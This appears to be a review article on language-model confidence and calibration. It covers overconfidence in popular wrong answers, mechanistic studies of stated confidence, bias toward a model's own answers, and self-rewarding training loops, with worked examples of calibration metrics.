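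The human ratings may also understate the difference in style. Participants could read the stories in English or Italian, and 105 of the 115 were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so many participants may have compared AI-written stories with AI translations of human ones.

Predictability could plausibly explain Llama's preference, since Llama tended to give stories with higher perplexity lower ratings on all 11 qualities, even novelty and surprise. But that correlation pools AI and human stories, which also differ in prompts and polish. Among the AI stories alone, Tutone and colleagues found a very weak correlation in the opposite direction, though Llama gave so many of these stories full marks that their ratings varied little. Among the human stories, both people and Llama tended to give lower ratings to those with higher perplexity.

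This evidence comes from a single judge that had already been post-trained, so it can't show whether post-training produced the preference. Nik Khah and Bahreini's judges never compared a human story with an AI one. Having the base and post-trained versions of a large judge compare the same human and AI stories would connect the two studies.

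## High confidence in wrong answers that name well-known people and places

A model that can't correctly identify a film's director may name a more famous one and, when assessing its own answer, give it a high probability. It may be using how well known the name is as a cue that the answer is correct. If so, the error resembles that of people who feel surer of an answer because it comes to mind easily.

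In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in questions about who directed a film (10,964 questions), who performed a song (2,157) and where a basketball player was born (13,309). They tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. They measured a name's popularity by the number of languages in which it has a Wikipedia page. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the name in the question and the name in the answer. Both numbers stand in for how often the names appeared in the training data, which are not public.

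### How often the wrong answer is the better-known one

About 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more popular than the right ones, depending on the subject. Across the five open models, the share was 48% to 64% for films, 44% to 60% for songs and 69% to 79% for basketball.

These figures are less striking than they look. If a model picked its wrong answers at random from the right answers to other questions in the set, about half of them would be more popular than the right answer. The share would be higher if the model mostly failed on questions with obscure answers, as GPT-3.5 did. Only the basketball figures are clearly above what random picking would produce. When GPT-3.5 got a film's director wrong, it did not typically name a more famous one. The right director had Wikipedia pages in a median of 21 languages, compared with 5 for the director it named.

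Basketball players' birthplaces fit the pattern much better. When GPT-3.5 got a birthplace wrong, the right city had pages in a median of 75 languages, while the city it named had pages in 186. It kept naming the same well-known cities, so only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. Guessing a big city is reasonable when the birthplace is unknown, because big cities produce more players. High confidence in such guesses is the larger problem. Qwen2.5-7B got 4% of the birthplaces right, with an average confidence of 0.79.

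### Popularity and confidence in wrong answers

Ni and colleagues then tested whether models were more confident in wrong answers that were more popular. They used partial correlations, which show whether two quantities rise together with others held constant. The table gives the results for wrong answers only, and each figure controls for the other measure in the table and for the popularity of the name in the question. They left the Qwen2.5 models out of the basketball analysis because those models got so few answers right.

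| Model | Films: co-occurrence | Films: popularity | Songs: co-occurrence | Songs: popularity | Basketball: co-occurrence | Basketball: popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | −0.11 | 0.66 | −0.01 | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.01 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.21 | – | – |
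| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.17 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 | – | – |

For films and songs, every model was more confident in wrong answers that appeared in more articles together with the subject of the question. This pattern was as strong in the larger Qwen2.5 models as in the smallest one. The answer's own popularity was less consistently related to confidence, and not at all in GPT-3.5.

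In basketball both links nearly disappear, although this is where models most often named places that were too famous. Ni and colleagues suggest that the cities were all so popular that a bit more popularity made little difference, and that players and cities rarely appear in the same article. All three models were more confident in a wrong birthplace when the player was better known, with correlations of about 0.16.

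Training explains part of the link between confidence and well-known names for films and songs. Confidence here is the average probability of the tokens in the answer, and training raises the probability of names that appear often in the text, especially near the film or song in question. Confidence would therefore be expected to rise with how often a name appears, even if the model made no separate judgement of its answer.

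Averaging token probabilities probably strengthens the link between a name's fame and the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives "Steven" a probability of 0.3 and then gives "Spielberg" 0.98, because few other surnames are as likely to follow. Its confidence is (0.3 + 0.98)/2 = 0.64. An obscure director whose first name also gets 0.3 and whose surname gets 0.2 scores only 0.25. The first answer scores much higher mainly because a famous surname is easy to predict from the first name, which is weak evidence of who directed the film.

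### Whether models rely on these cues too much

Ni and colleagues also sorted each open model's answers into four groups by confidence and compared right and wrong answers within each group. This comparison can be used to check whether models rely too much on popularity. If confidence already took full account of co-occurrence, right and wrong answers in the same group should have about the same co-occurrence.

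For films, right answers shared 10 to 16 more articles with the question than wrong answers did, averaged over the models in each group. Most of the differences for songs were in the same direction. So these models gave co-occurrence too little weight, even though it also raised their confidence in wrong answers.

The popularity of the answer gives a different result for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. In seven of the eight confidence groups, the right director was less famous than the wrong one, by 6 to 13 languages. This is consistent with the two models relying too much on a director's fame. For songs and basketball, however, their right answers were more popular than their wrong ones in every group.

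### Adding popularity to a confidence estimate

Ni and colleagues propose a correction that uses this. They trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer is right, using the model's confidence, the popularity of the names in the question and answer, and how often those names appear together. Half of the answers were used for training and the other half for testing. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and the calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

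Most of that improvement is possible without using popularity. The table compares the correction with isotonic regression, a standard method that adjusts confidence to match past accuracy and uses no other information. The last column shows the share of answers each method correctly classified as right or wrong.

| Method | Average confidence in wrong answers | ECE | Correctly sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
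| Token probability alone | 0.765 | 0.356 | 77.1% |
| Isotonic regression, no popularity | 0.305 | 0.038 | 77.1% |
| Network with all popularity measures | 0.254 | 0.050 | 83.7% |

Isotonic regression produces 90% of the fall in confidence and a slightly lower expected calibration error. Popularity instead improves discrimination. Adding co-occurrence to a network that used only confidence raised its AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877.

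A method could also lower confidence in wrong answers by lowering it everywhere. Ni and colleagues do not report confidence in right answers after the correction, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. About half the test answers were right, because the researchers balanced the most lopsided sets. With an ECE of 0.050, average confidence must be within 0.05 of accuracy, so if *r* is the average confidence in right answers,

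½ × 0.254 + ½ × *r* ≈ 0.5,

which gives *r* ≈ 0.75, with a possible range of 0.65 to 0.85. Before the correction, Ni and colleagues found it consistently high, and the same reasoning puts it at about 0.95, assuming the models were overconfident throughout. The correction thus makes models less sure of right answers too, but the gap between right and wrong answers grows from about 0.2 to 0.5.

The method needs a Wikipedia search for each answer, and a system that can find articles mentioning both the film and the director could read them to check the answer. Having the model estimate the popularity measures avoids the search, but then the method sorts only 79.0% of answers correctly.

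### Multiple-choice questions with famous wrong answers

The six models are old by late 2026, and Ni and colleagues observed popularity without varying it. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, varied it directly and included some newer models. They turned 12,210 factual questions into four-option multiple-choice questions, each in two versions with the same right answer. In one version, all the wrong options had more Wikipedia page views than the right one, and in the other they all had fewer. Page views are a fair guide to a name's predictability. Across 22 open models, they correlated with the log-probability of the name on its own at 0.70 on average.

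The paper's headline result is a correlation of −0.89, for one model, between choosing correctly and the popularity of the chosen option. It comes from the version with famous wrong options, where the right answer is always the least popular. Any mistake in that version means choosing a more popular option, so the design produces much of the correlation, and accuracy is a better test.

| Models | Random wrong options | Famous wrong options | Obscure wrong options |
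|---|---|---|---|
| 22 open models (average, all questions) | 42.5% | 43.8% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (874 questions) | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (874 questions) | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Famous wrong options did not make the open models less accurate. An effect could still be hidden in these averages, because some famous names are easy to rule out and because the researchers reused the random options whenever they lacked enough obscure ones. Claude and Gemini scored about 9 points lower with famous wrong options than with obscure ones. Popularity was only weakly correlated with plausibility as rated by GPT-4o (at most 0.23), which is evidence against the explanation that famous options are just more plausible. The lower scores are the best evidence here that a well-known name can lead a model to choose a wrong answer.

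The open models' average confidence was 0.53 for options of low popularity, 0.57 for medium and 0.52 for high, so the results don't show that the models are more confident in well-known names. Confidence in this experiment was the probability of the letter A, B, C or D, so the predictability of the name itself did not affect it. The earlier study's link between confidence and popularity disappears here, which suggests that much of it came from scoring the tokens of the name. The comparison is loose, though, since these averages combine right and wrong answers.

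In another version, the right answer was "None of the above". Models chose it 11% of the time and the most famous name 34% of the time, which leaves 55% for the two obscure names, averaging about 27% each. The models mostly avoided "None of the above" and modestly preferred the famous name.

Warning four models that popular options might be wrong changed their accuracy by between −4.2 and +2.8 points. Abdallah and colleagues had more success with a correction that lowers the probability of popular options. When the wrong options were famous, it raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8%, but always choosing the least popular option would have scored 100% on those questions. When the wrong options were random, the gain was 7 points, partly because most right answers in the question sets are obscure.

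The usefulness of popularity as a cue also depends on the model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout on 600 subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Between 51% and 54% of Llama 4 Scout's claims were correct whether the subject was famous or obscure, so fame was hardly a sign of reliability for that model.

### Holding on to true statements

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, studied how familiarity affects a model's acceptance of true statements. They asked 21 open models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither, then asked again after 100 invented statements. Some came from well-known fiction, for example that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and others used made-up names, for example that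 Norminsk is in Jamoates. The models gave the names from fiction higher probabilities than the made-up names, which supports treating the fictional ones as more familiar.

After the fictional statements, the median model stopped accepting 27% of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before. After the made-up names, it stopped accepting 51% to 53%. For word definitions, the figures were 34% after the fictional statements and 49% to 67% after the made-up names. The difference was less clear for medical statements.

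A hundred nonsense statements may make "neither true nor false" look like the expected answer. In a second test, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise true statements from the models' internal activity, and labelled the invented statements as true during training. This changed the classification of fewer than 8% of true statements, so the information separating true from false seems to have been largely intact.

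The experiment measures how easily models give up true statements, not how confident they are in false ones. The more relevant result here is that in 15 of the 21 models, the true statements they gave up included some about rare or obscure things, such as nard, a plant used in perfume. Dies and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because another language model proposed the themes.

### Recognising a name and deciding to answer

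A model that lacks a fact can also decline to answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined this behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier model from the company, by looking for features, which are patterns of internal activity that can be matched to a concept. Some features promote a refusal by default, and features for known names suppress them. A famous name can therefore suppress the refusal even when the model doesn't know the requested fact. This could help explain why the models asked the basketball questions were surer of wrong birthplaces for better-known players, though nobody has looked for the same features in those models.

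Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with factual questions, of which there are 3,000 according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined).

Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort have the lowest rate, 4%. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answers about 12% of questions wrong, or about 57% of the 21% it doesn't get right.

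A model can therefore have a high rate but few wrong answers overall, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rates are not comparable with those from before October 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy.

These figures measure willingness to answer, so they don't show whether Claude Fable 5.2's wrong answers tend to be more famous than the right ones. Researchers could test this by comparing the popularity of each wrong answer with that of the right answer and of random guesses of the same kind.

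## What a model draws on when it states its confidence

The studies of famous names measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or of an option's letter, so the models did not have to state their confidence. A model that states its confidence generates new text, such as "80%". That figure could depend on how probable the answer was, on a further check of the answer, or on a tendency to state high confidence. The comparison with human fluency holds only if the figure varies with how easily the model produced the answer.

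### First-order and second-order confidence

Neuroscientists who study decisions explain confidence in two ways. In a first-order account, the signal that produces a decision also determines the confidence in it. For example, someone judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right builds up evidence for each direction, picks the direction with stronger evidence, and feels more confident the bigger the difference. In a second-order account, a separate process evaluates the decision, using information that only partly overlaps with the information used to make it.

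In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) apply two accounts of confidence to language models. Under the first-order account, stated confidence is a readout of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Under the second-order account, the model assesses how well the answer fits the question.

The accounts differ most in their predictions about mistakes. If confidence is a readout of log-probability, a model that assigns high probability to a wrong answer must also state high confidence in it. If confidence comes from a separate check, as in a second-order account, the model could give the same wrong answer and then rate it as doubtful. But a separate check can also be biased, just as people tend to overrate an option once they have chosen it. Evidence for a second-order account would therefore rule out the simplest form of the fluency error, but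 it would not show that a model's confidence is well founded.

### Tracing confidence inside a model

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind mainly studied Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The model first answered each question. In a second prompt, they showed it the question and its answer and asked it to rate the answer, without any reasoning, in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

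The line break right after the answer and the colon just before the model's rating turned out to matter in this prompt. A model can use only earlier text, so its activity at the line break cannot depend on the later request for a rating. If that activity already carries the model's confidence, the model must work out its confidence automatically once the answer is complete, not only when asked.

In the first experiment, which used activation steering, the researchers averaged the model's activity separately over 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance", and took the difference as a direction. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction should reflect confidence rather than correctness. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings of other answers, and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the colon also worked,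 but in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token after the line break had no effect.

Patching tests whether activity at one place is enough to restore a behaviour. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which lowered confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the original activity only at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it only at the next token recovered none.

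To test whether the line break carries only the content of the answer, which the model then judges later, the researchers swapped the activity at the line break between questions. High-rated answers got lower ratings when they received activity from doubtful answers, and doubtful answers got higher ratings when they received activity from confident ones. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had less effect. If the line break carried only content, content from another answer should have changed the ratings in much the same way whichever answer it came from.

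Finally, the researchers blocked attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier parts of a text. In a shortened prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. This suggests that the information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

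These effects are clear but partial. Patching recovered only a quarter of the confidence, and blocking the link between the colon and the line break had no effect with the full prompt. Kumaran and colleagues think the information took other routes through the hundred or so tokens of instructions between the two. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, erasing the activity at the line break also had no effect, apparently because the model's written reasoning carried the same information. So the line break holds information about confidence that the model can use, but the experiments don't show how much of its stated confidence normally depends on it.

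### More than log-probability

To find out what this information consists of, Kumaran and colleagues summarised the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways: the average, the lowest, the highest, the variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these measures explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38.0%. The main text gives the 38.0% as the total, but the appendix gives it as the amount the activity adds to the six measures. In either case, log-probability explains little of the model's stated confidence.

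The researchers also steered, patched and erased activity just before the answer, where the model computes probabilities for the answer's first token. None of these interventions affected the confidence rating. The researchers conclude that stated confidence reflects a second-order evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

The comparison between 10.0% and 38.0% favours the model's activity because the 10.0% comes from six summary numbers, while the 38.0% comes from thousands of measurements taken at a place that helps to produce the rating. The log-probabilities also came from the first run and the ratings from the second, and ratings from the two runs correlated at only 0.63. This mismatch does not explain the weak result, because average log-probability explained less of the ratings in the first run (4.9%) than in the second (8.4%).

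A bigger problem is the step from "more than log-probability" to "an evaluation of fit", because log-probability is only one sign of familiarity. Gemma might also rate an answer highly because it names someone famous, or because the names in the question and answer often appear together, and activity at the line break could carry both signals. Ni and colleagues found that co-occurrence helped to predict correctness even when token probability was already known, which suggests that such signals are not redundant. Adding popularity and co-occurrence to the six measures would show how much of the 38.0% could still be attributed to a check.

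Gemma's stated confidence was no better than the average log-probability of its answers at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. In the four smaller models that Cacioli tested on general-knowledge questions, log-probability had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.85. Gemma's ratings followed log-probability only weakly, so this model's problem looks more like too little reliance on ease than too much.

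Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, concludes that log-probabilities track the evidence for an answer and its correctness, while stated confidence is closer to a measure of how ready the model is to commit to it.

### What models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy

If models can check their answers, training should be able to improve this ability. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model had to predict, before answering, how much probability it would give to the correct option. The researchers read this prediction from a probe, a small added component, rather than from the model's words. They tested the models on topics that the training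 questions did not cover.

Before training, the confidence the models stated in words barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, a probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73. Some of the gain may come from using a probe instead of stated confidence.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with a second quantity, output consistency:

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*,

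where *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. *H* is then 0.168, log 4 is 1.386, and consistency is 0.88, although the model's accuracy on this question is 0.01. Confidence that follows consistency will be high for a mistake like this.

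On new medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions followed consistency (a correlation of 0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, they followed accuracy (0.99) more closely than consistency (0.84), probably because the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones covered new specialties such as ophthalmology. Models trained on arithmetic also went back to following consistency when tested on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions tended to be closer to consistency the less a question resembled the training data.

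Consistency comes from the same probabilities that decide the answer, so what generalised here looks like first-order confidence. Yax and colleagues compare the tracking of accuracy to what an outside observer could learn by watching which topics the model does well on. They argue that a model has access only to its own beliefs, and a firmly held false belief may produce the same internal signal as a true one. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, which is chance level, even though it reliably chose a wrong option on many of them.

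This doesn't directly contradict the results for Gemma 3 27B, because Gemma rated free-form answers after giving them and had no special training, while the ten models learned to make predictions before answering. The six log-probability measures also describe only Gemma's answer, not how it spread probability over the alternatives, so the information at the line break could include consistency. If so, part of the apparent second-order check would be a first-order signal that the six measures missed.

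### Higher confidence in a model's own answers

A model can also become surer of an answer simply because the answer is its own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, preprint; journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). In a second prompt, they let the model reconsider and either showed it its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". They measured confidence as the adjusted probability of the option's letter, not as a statement in words.

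When the second prompt hid the answer and gave no advice, the model's confidence was almost exactly right. When the prompt showed the answer, confidence was too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this gave the model no new information.

Across all types of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not. Repetition could explain some of this difference, because a letter that has just appeared in the conversation is easier to predict. It can't explain all of it, because the difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model, even though the same letter was visible. In that experiment, the rates were 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

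In a test that asked which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one. Gemma corrected it 74.5% of the time, so it was not merely copying either.

The same model also gave way too easily to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% sure of an answer and learns that an adviser who is right 70% of the time chose the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

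0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

When its own answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to such advice 2.58 times as strongly as it should have, on average. In this example, a reaction of that size would lower its confidence to 0.37 and make it switch. Gemma even relied heavily on advice that had no validity as a cue. When told that the advice was no better than a coin toss, it still usually switched unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77.

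*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar preference in six open models, whose confidence was up to 26% higher in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Because the wording was the same, its predictability is unlikely to explain the difference, unless the same words are more predictable to a model in its own turn of a conversation than in a user's.

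Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence in wrong answers. They asked Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions, then had them rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the right one and measured how much the model's preference for high ratings over low ones changed. They then traced the cases where this preference fell sharply. On two of the question sets, removing the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than half a million, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings.

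As a control, they tried other replacements with Qwen. For example, when Qwen had called a man named Henry Feilden an architect, they substituted the phrases below. The last column gives the average change over many such questions.

| Replacement | Example | Change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
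| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount no matter what replaced the model's own answer. If confidence varied gradually with how predictable the answer was, an absurd phrase like "board game" should have lowered it far more than "priest" did, unless any replacement was enough to bring it close to the minimum. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident "in what it said, not in what is true".

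This result is partly due to how the researchers chose their cases, because they kept only those in which the right answer lowered confidence. As a control, they also examined cases in which the right answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were all different from those in the first set. Qwen may therefore have a second mechanism that does respond to truth, and the control doesn't show how often each mechanism prevails.

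### Correcting stated confidence

Lowering a model's confidence equally on every answer is not enough to correct its self-evaluation. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, most of all on difficult tests, but underconfident on easy ones. A uniform cut would therefore worsen calibration on easy tests. It would also leave the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged, so it could not improve discrimination between right and wrong answers.

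*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* proposes presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, which improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining. This would improve discrimination between right and wrong answers only if models overrate the wrong ones they write more than the right ones.

Zhao and colleagues steered the ten components most responsible for overconfidence. They report calibration error and the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise the Brier score, so lower is better. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

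| Steering strength | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |

As the strength rose from 0.5 to 0.6, calibration improved but the Brier score got worse. The model's answers did not change, so at the best-calibrated setting its confidence appears to have become less able to separate right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would show how much discrimination was lost. On MMLU, the best settings lowered ECE by only 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

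Platt scaling, a simpler method that fits a curve from stated confidence to past accuracy, did even better on PopQA, reducing Llama's ECE to 0.008. It needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong, and it normally doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so it improves only calibration.

Comparing each answer with alternatives can change how a model's answers rank by confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) mentions a method by Wang and Stengel-Eskin that has the model write alternative answers and uses them to calibrate its confidence. In a simple version of the idea, a model that states 90% for its answer might, when asked separately, state 80% and 70% for two alternatives, although only one of the three can be right. Dividing by the total gives 90/240, or 38%. If the alternatives had received 6% and 4%, the result would be 90%. Two answers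 with the same stated confidence can therefore get different values, so discrimination can improve as well as calibration. But a model that firmly believes a wrong answer will give the alternatives little confidence, and the wrong answer will keep its high value. The same could happen if the wrong answer is much more famous than the alternatives.

Training with a scoring rule can also improve both. Cacioli mentions ConfTuner, by Li and colleagues, which fine-tunes models with a rule similar to the Brier score. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *c*, its expected penalty is

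*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*²,

which is lowest when *c* = *p*. The model therefore does best by giving each answer its actual chance of being right. Yax and colleagues' training also penalised squared errors and has the same optimum. Its correlation of 0.73 with accuracy is a gain in discrimination, since correlation ignores whether confidence is too high or too low overall. On unfamiliar topics, though, most of that gain came from following consistency, which does not expose firmly held errors.

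Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state, in a single response, a confidence that matches how often it answers correctly across repeated samples. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The paper calls this self-consistency, but the method checks answers against an answer key, so ten identical wrong answers get a target of 5%.

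The preregistered version trained only on the 1,107 questions where the model's most frequent answer was right. It failed, and Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000.

| Training | AUROC | Accuracy | Answers with near-maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.554 | 57.2% | 97.7% |
| Preregistered: 1,107 questions | 0.509 | 49.6% | 98.4% |
| Exploratory: all 2,000 questions | 0.774 | 49.7% | 49.8% |

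The smaller set contained almost no examples of low confidence, so the model learned to state 95% for nearly everything. When it was trained on all the questions, its discrimination improved substantially and exceeded that of a measure based on the probabilities of the first token (0.701). Shuffling the confidence targets between questions removed the gain, so the model had learned more than a format. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points, perhaps because the training examples now included the model's own wrong answers. However, it fell just as much in the preregistered version, which left those answers out.

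Cacioli did not measure calibration, but the results allow a rough check. The model nearly always gave a confidence of 5% or 95%. Answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time and answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, so confidence was about 17 points too low in the first case and 18 points too high in the second. Replacing these values with 22% and 77% would correct this on similar questions without affecting discrimination. The new values would probably not hold on MMLU, which was not part of the training and where AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

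## Training a model on rewards from its own confidence

When a model supplies its own reward during training, a biased grade changes the model, which doesn't happen when a judge only grades a finished text. Training makes the over-rewarded answer more likely, and the changed model then writes and judges the next batch.

Suppose a model's most common answer to a question is wrong and appears in 40% of its attempts. If each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer, its share of attempts rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and then 91%. After four rounds, the model's confidence in the wrong answer is high, although training has added no information about the question.

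### A model that marks its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B grade its own answers. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and scored each out of 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for direct preference optimization, and the resulting model repeated the process.

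GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time at the start, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%. Its answers more than doubled in length, which may have biased GPT-4 in their favour, but the researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts also favoured the later models.

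Two rounds are too few to reveal a bias that builds up slowly. The scoring instructions also gave a point to answers "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", which comes close to rewarding the model for its own habits. The model improved little in mathematics, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods in general do poorly in mathematics.

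### Verdicts, agreement and token probabilities

The reward can come from three sources. The first is the model's own judgment of its answer. The second is agreement between repeated attempts at the same question, where attempts that reach a common answer earn more. The third is the probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote.

Only token probabilities reward ease of generation directly. If the reward is an answer's average log-probability, it depends only on the quantity researchers use to measure how predictable a text is to a judge. Agreement between attempts rewards ease less directly. The share of attempts that reach an answer estimates the total probability of all the ways the model could reach it, so the wording of any single attempt doesn't matter. The model's verdicts on its own answers reward ease only if it favours predictable text as a judge, though they can also reflect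 the preference some large judges show for their own wrong answers.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that confidence is a useful reward only while it correlates with correctness, and that training can weaken this correlation. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) found an example in training that rewards correct final answers. The model's uncertainty at key tokens fell in both right and wrong attempts, but further in the wrong ones. By the end, the model was more confident at those tokens in wrong attempts than in right ones, so rewarding confidence there would have favoured mistakes.

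### Measuring errors in the reward

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, argue that self-reward fails mainly because it over-rewards confident mistakes. They define three measures of what goes wrong. The first is noise, the average gap between the reward an attempt gets, *r*, and the reward a perfect checker would give it, *r*\*:

noise = average of |*r* − *r*\*|.

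A majority reward gives 1 to every attempt that matches the most common answer and 0 to the rest. A frequency reward gives each attempt the share of attempts that reached the same answer. If seven of ten attempts at a question share a wrong answer, two are right, and one makes a different error, the majority reward gives 1 to each of the seven and 0 to the other three. The frequency reward gives 0.7 to each of the seven, 0.2 to each correct attempt, and 0.1 to the remaining one.

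| Attempts | Correct reward | Majority reward | Frequency reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with the same wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 with the right answer | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 with another wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average error | – | 0.9 | 0.66 |

The majority reward is wrong for nine of the ten attempts. For the frequency reward, the average error is (7 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.8 + 0.1)/10 = 0.66.

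The improvement is smaller than it looks. The training method in these experiments, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. After that step, the popular wrong answer scores +0.65 under either reward. The right answers score −1.53 under the majority reward and −1.38 under the frequency reward, so training still pushes the model away from them. Another drawback of the frequency reward is that it gives correct attempts less than the full reward when the majority is right.

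Coupling measures how closely the reward follows the model's own opinion:

coupling = 1 − average of |*r* − *r̃*|,

where *r̃* is the reward that the model's own answers alone would produce. For a single model trained on majority or frequency rewards, the two are identical and coupling is always 1. A perfect checker would have a coupling of only 0.1 with the majority reward in the example. High coupling does no harm when the majority is right, since a perfect checker would then agree with it too.

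Skew compares under-rewarding of right attempts with over-rewarding of wrong ones:

skew = (total under-reward / total over-reward) − *p*/(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of attempts that are right. The second term is the ratio to expect if errors were equally likely on right and wrong attempts, so a negative skew means too much over-rewarding. For the majority reward in the example, it is 2/7 − 2/8 = +0.04. That is almost no skew, although seven mistakes earned full marks, because both right attempts lost theirs. Now add a second question on which eight of ten attempts agree on the right answer, so that the majority reward makes no errors. Over both questions, the skew is 2/7 − 10/10 = −0.71. The measure is therefore more informative for a batch of questions than for a single one.

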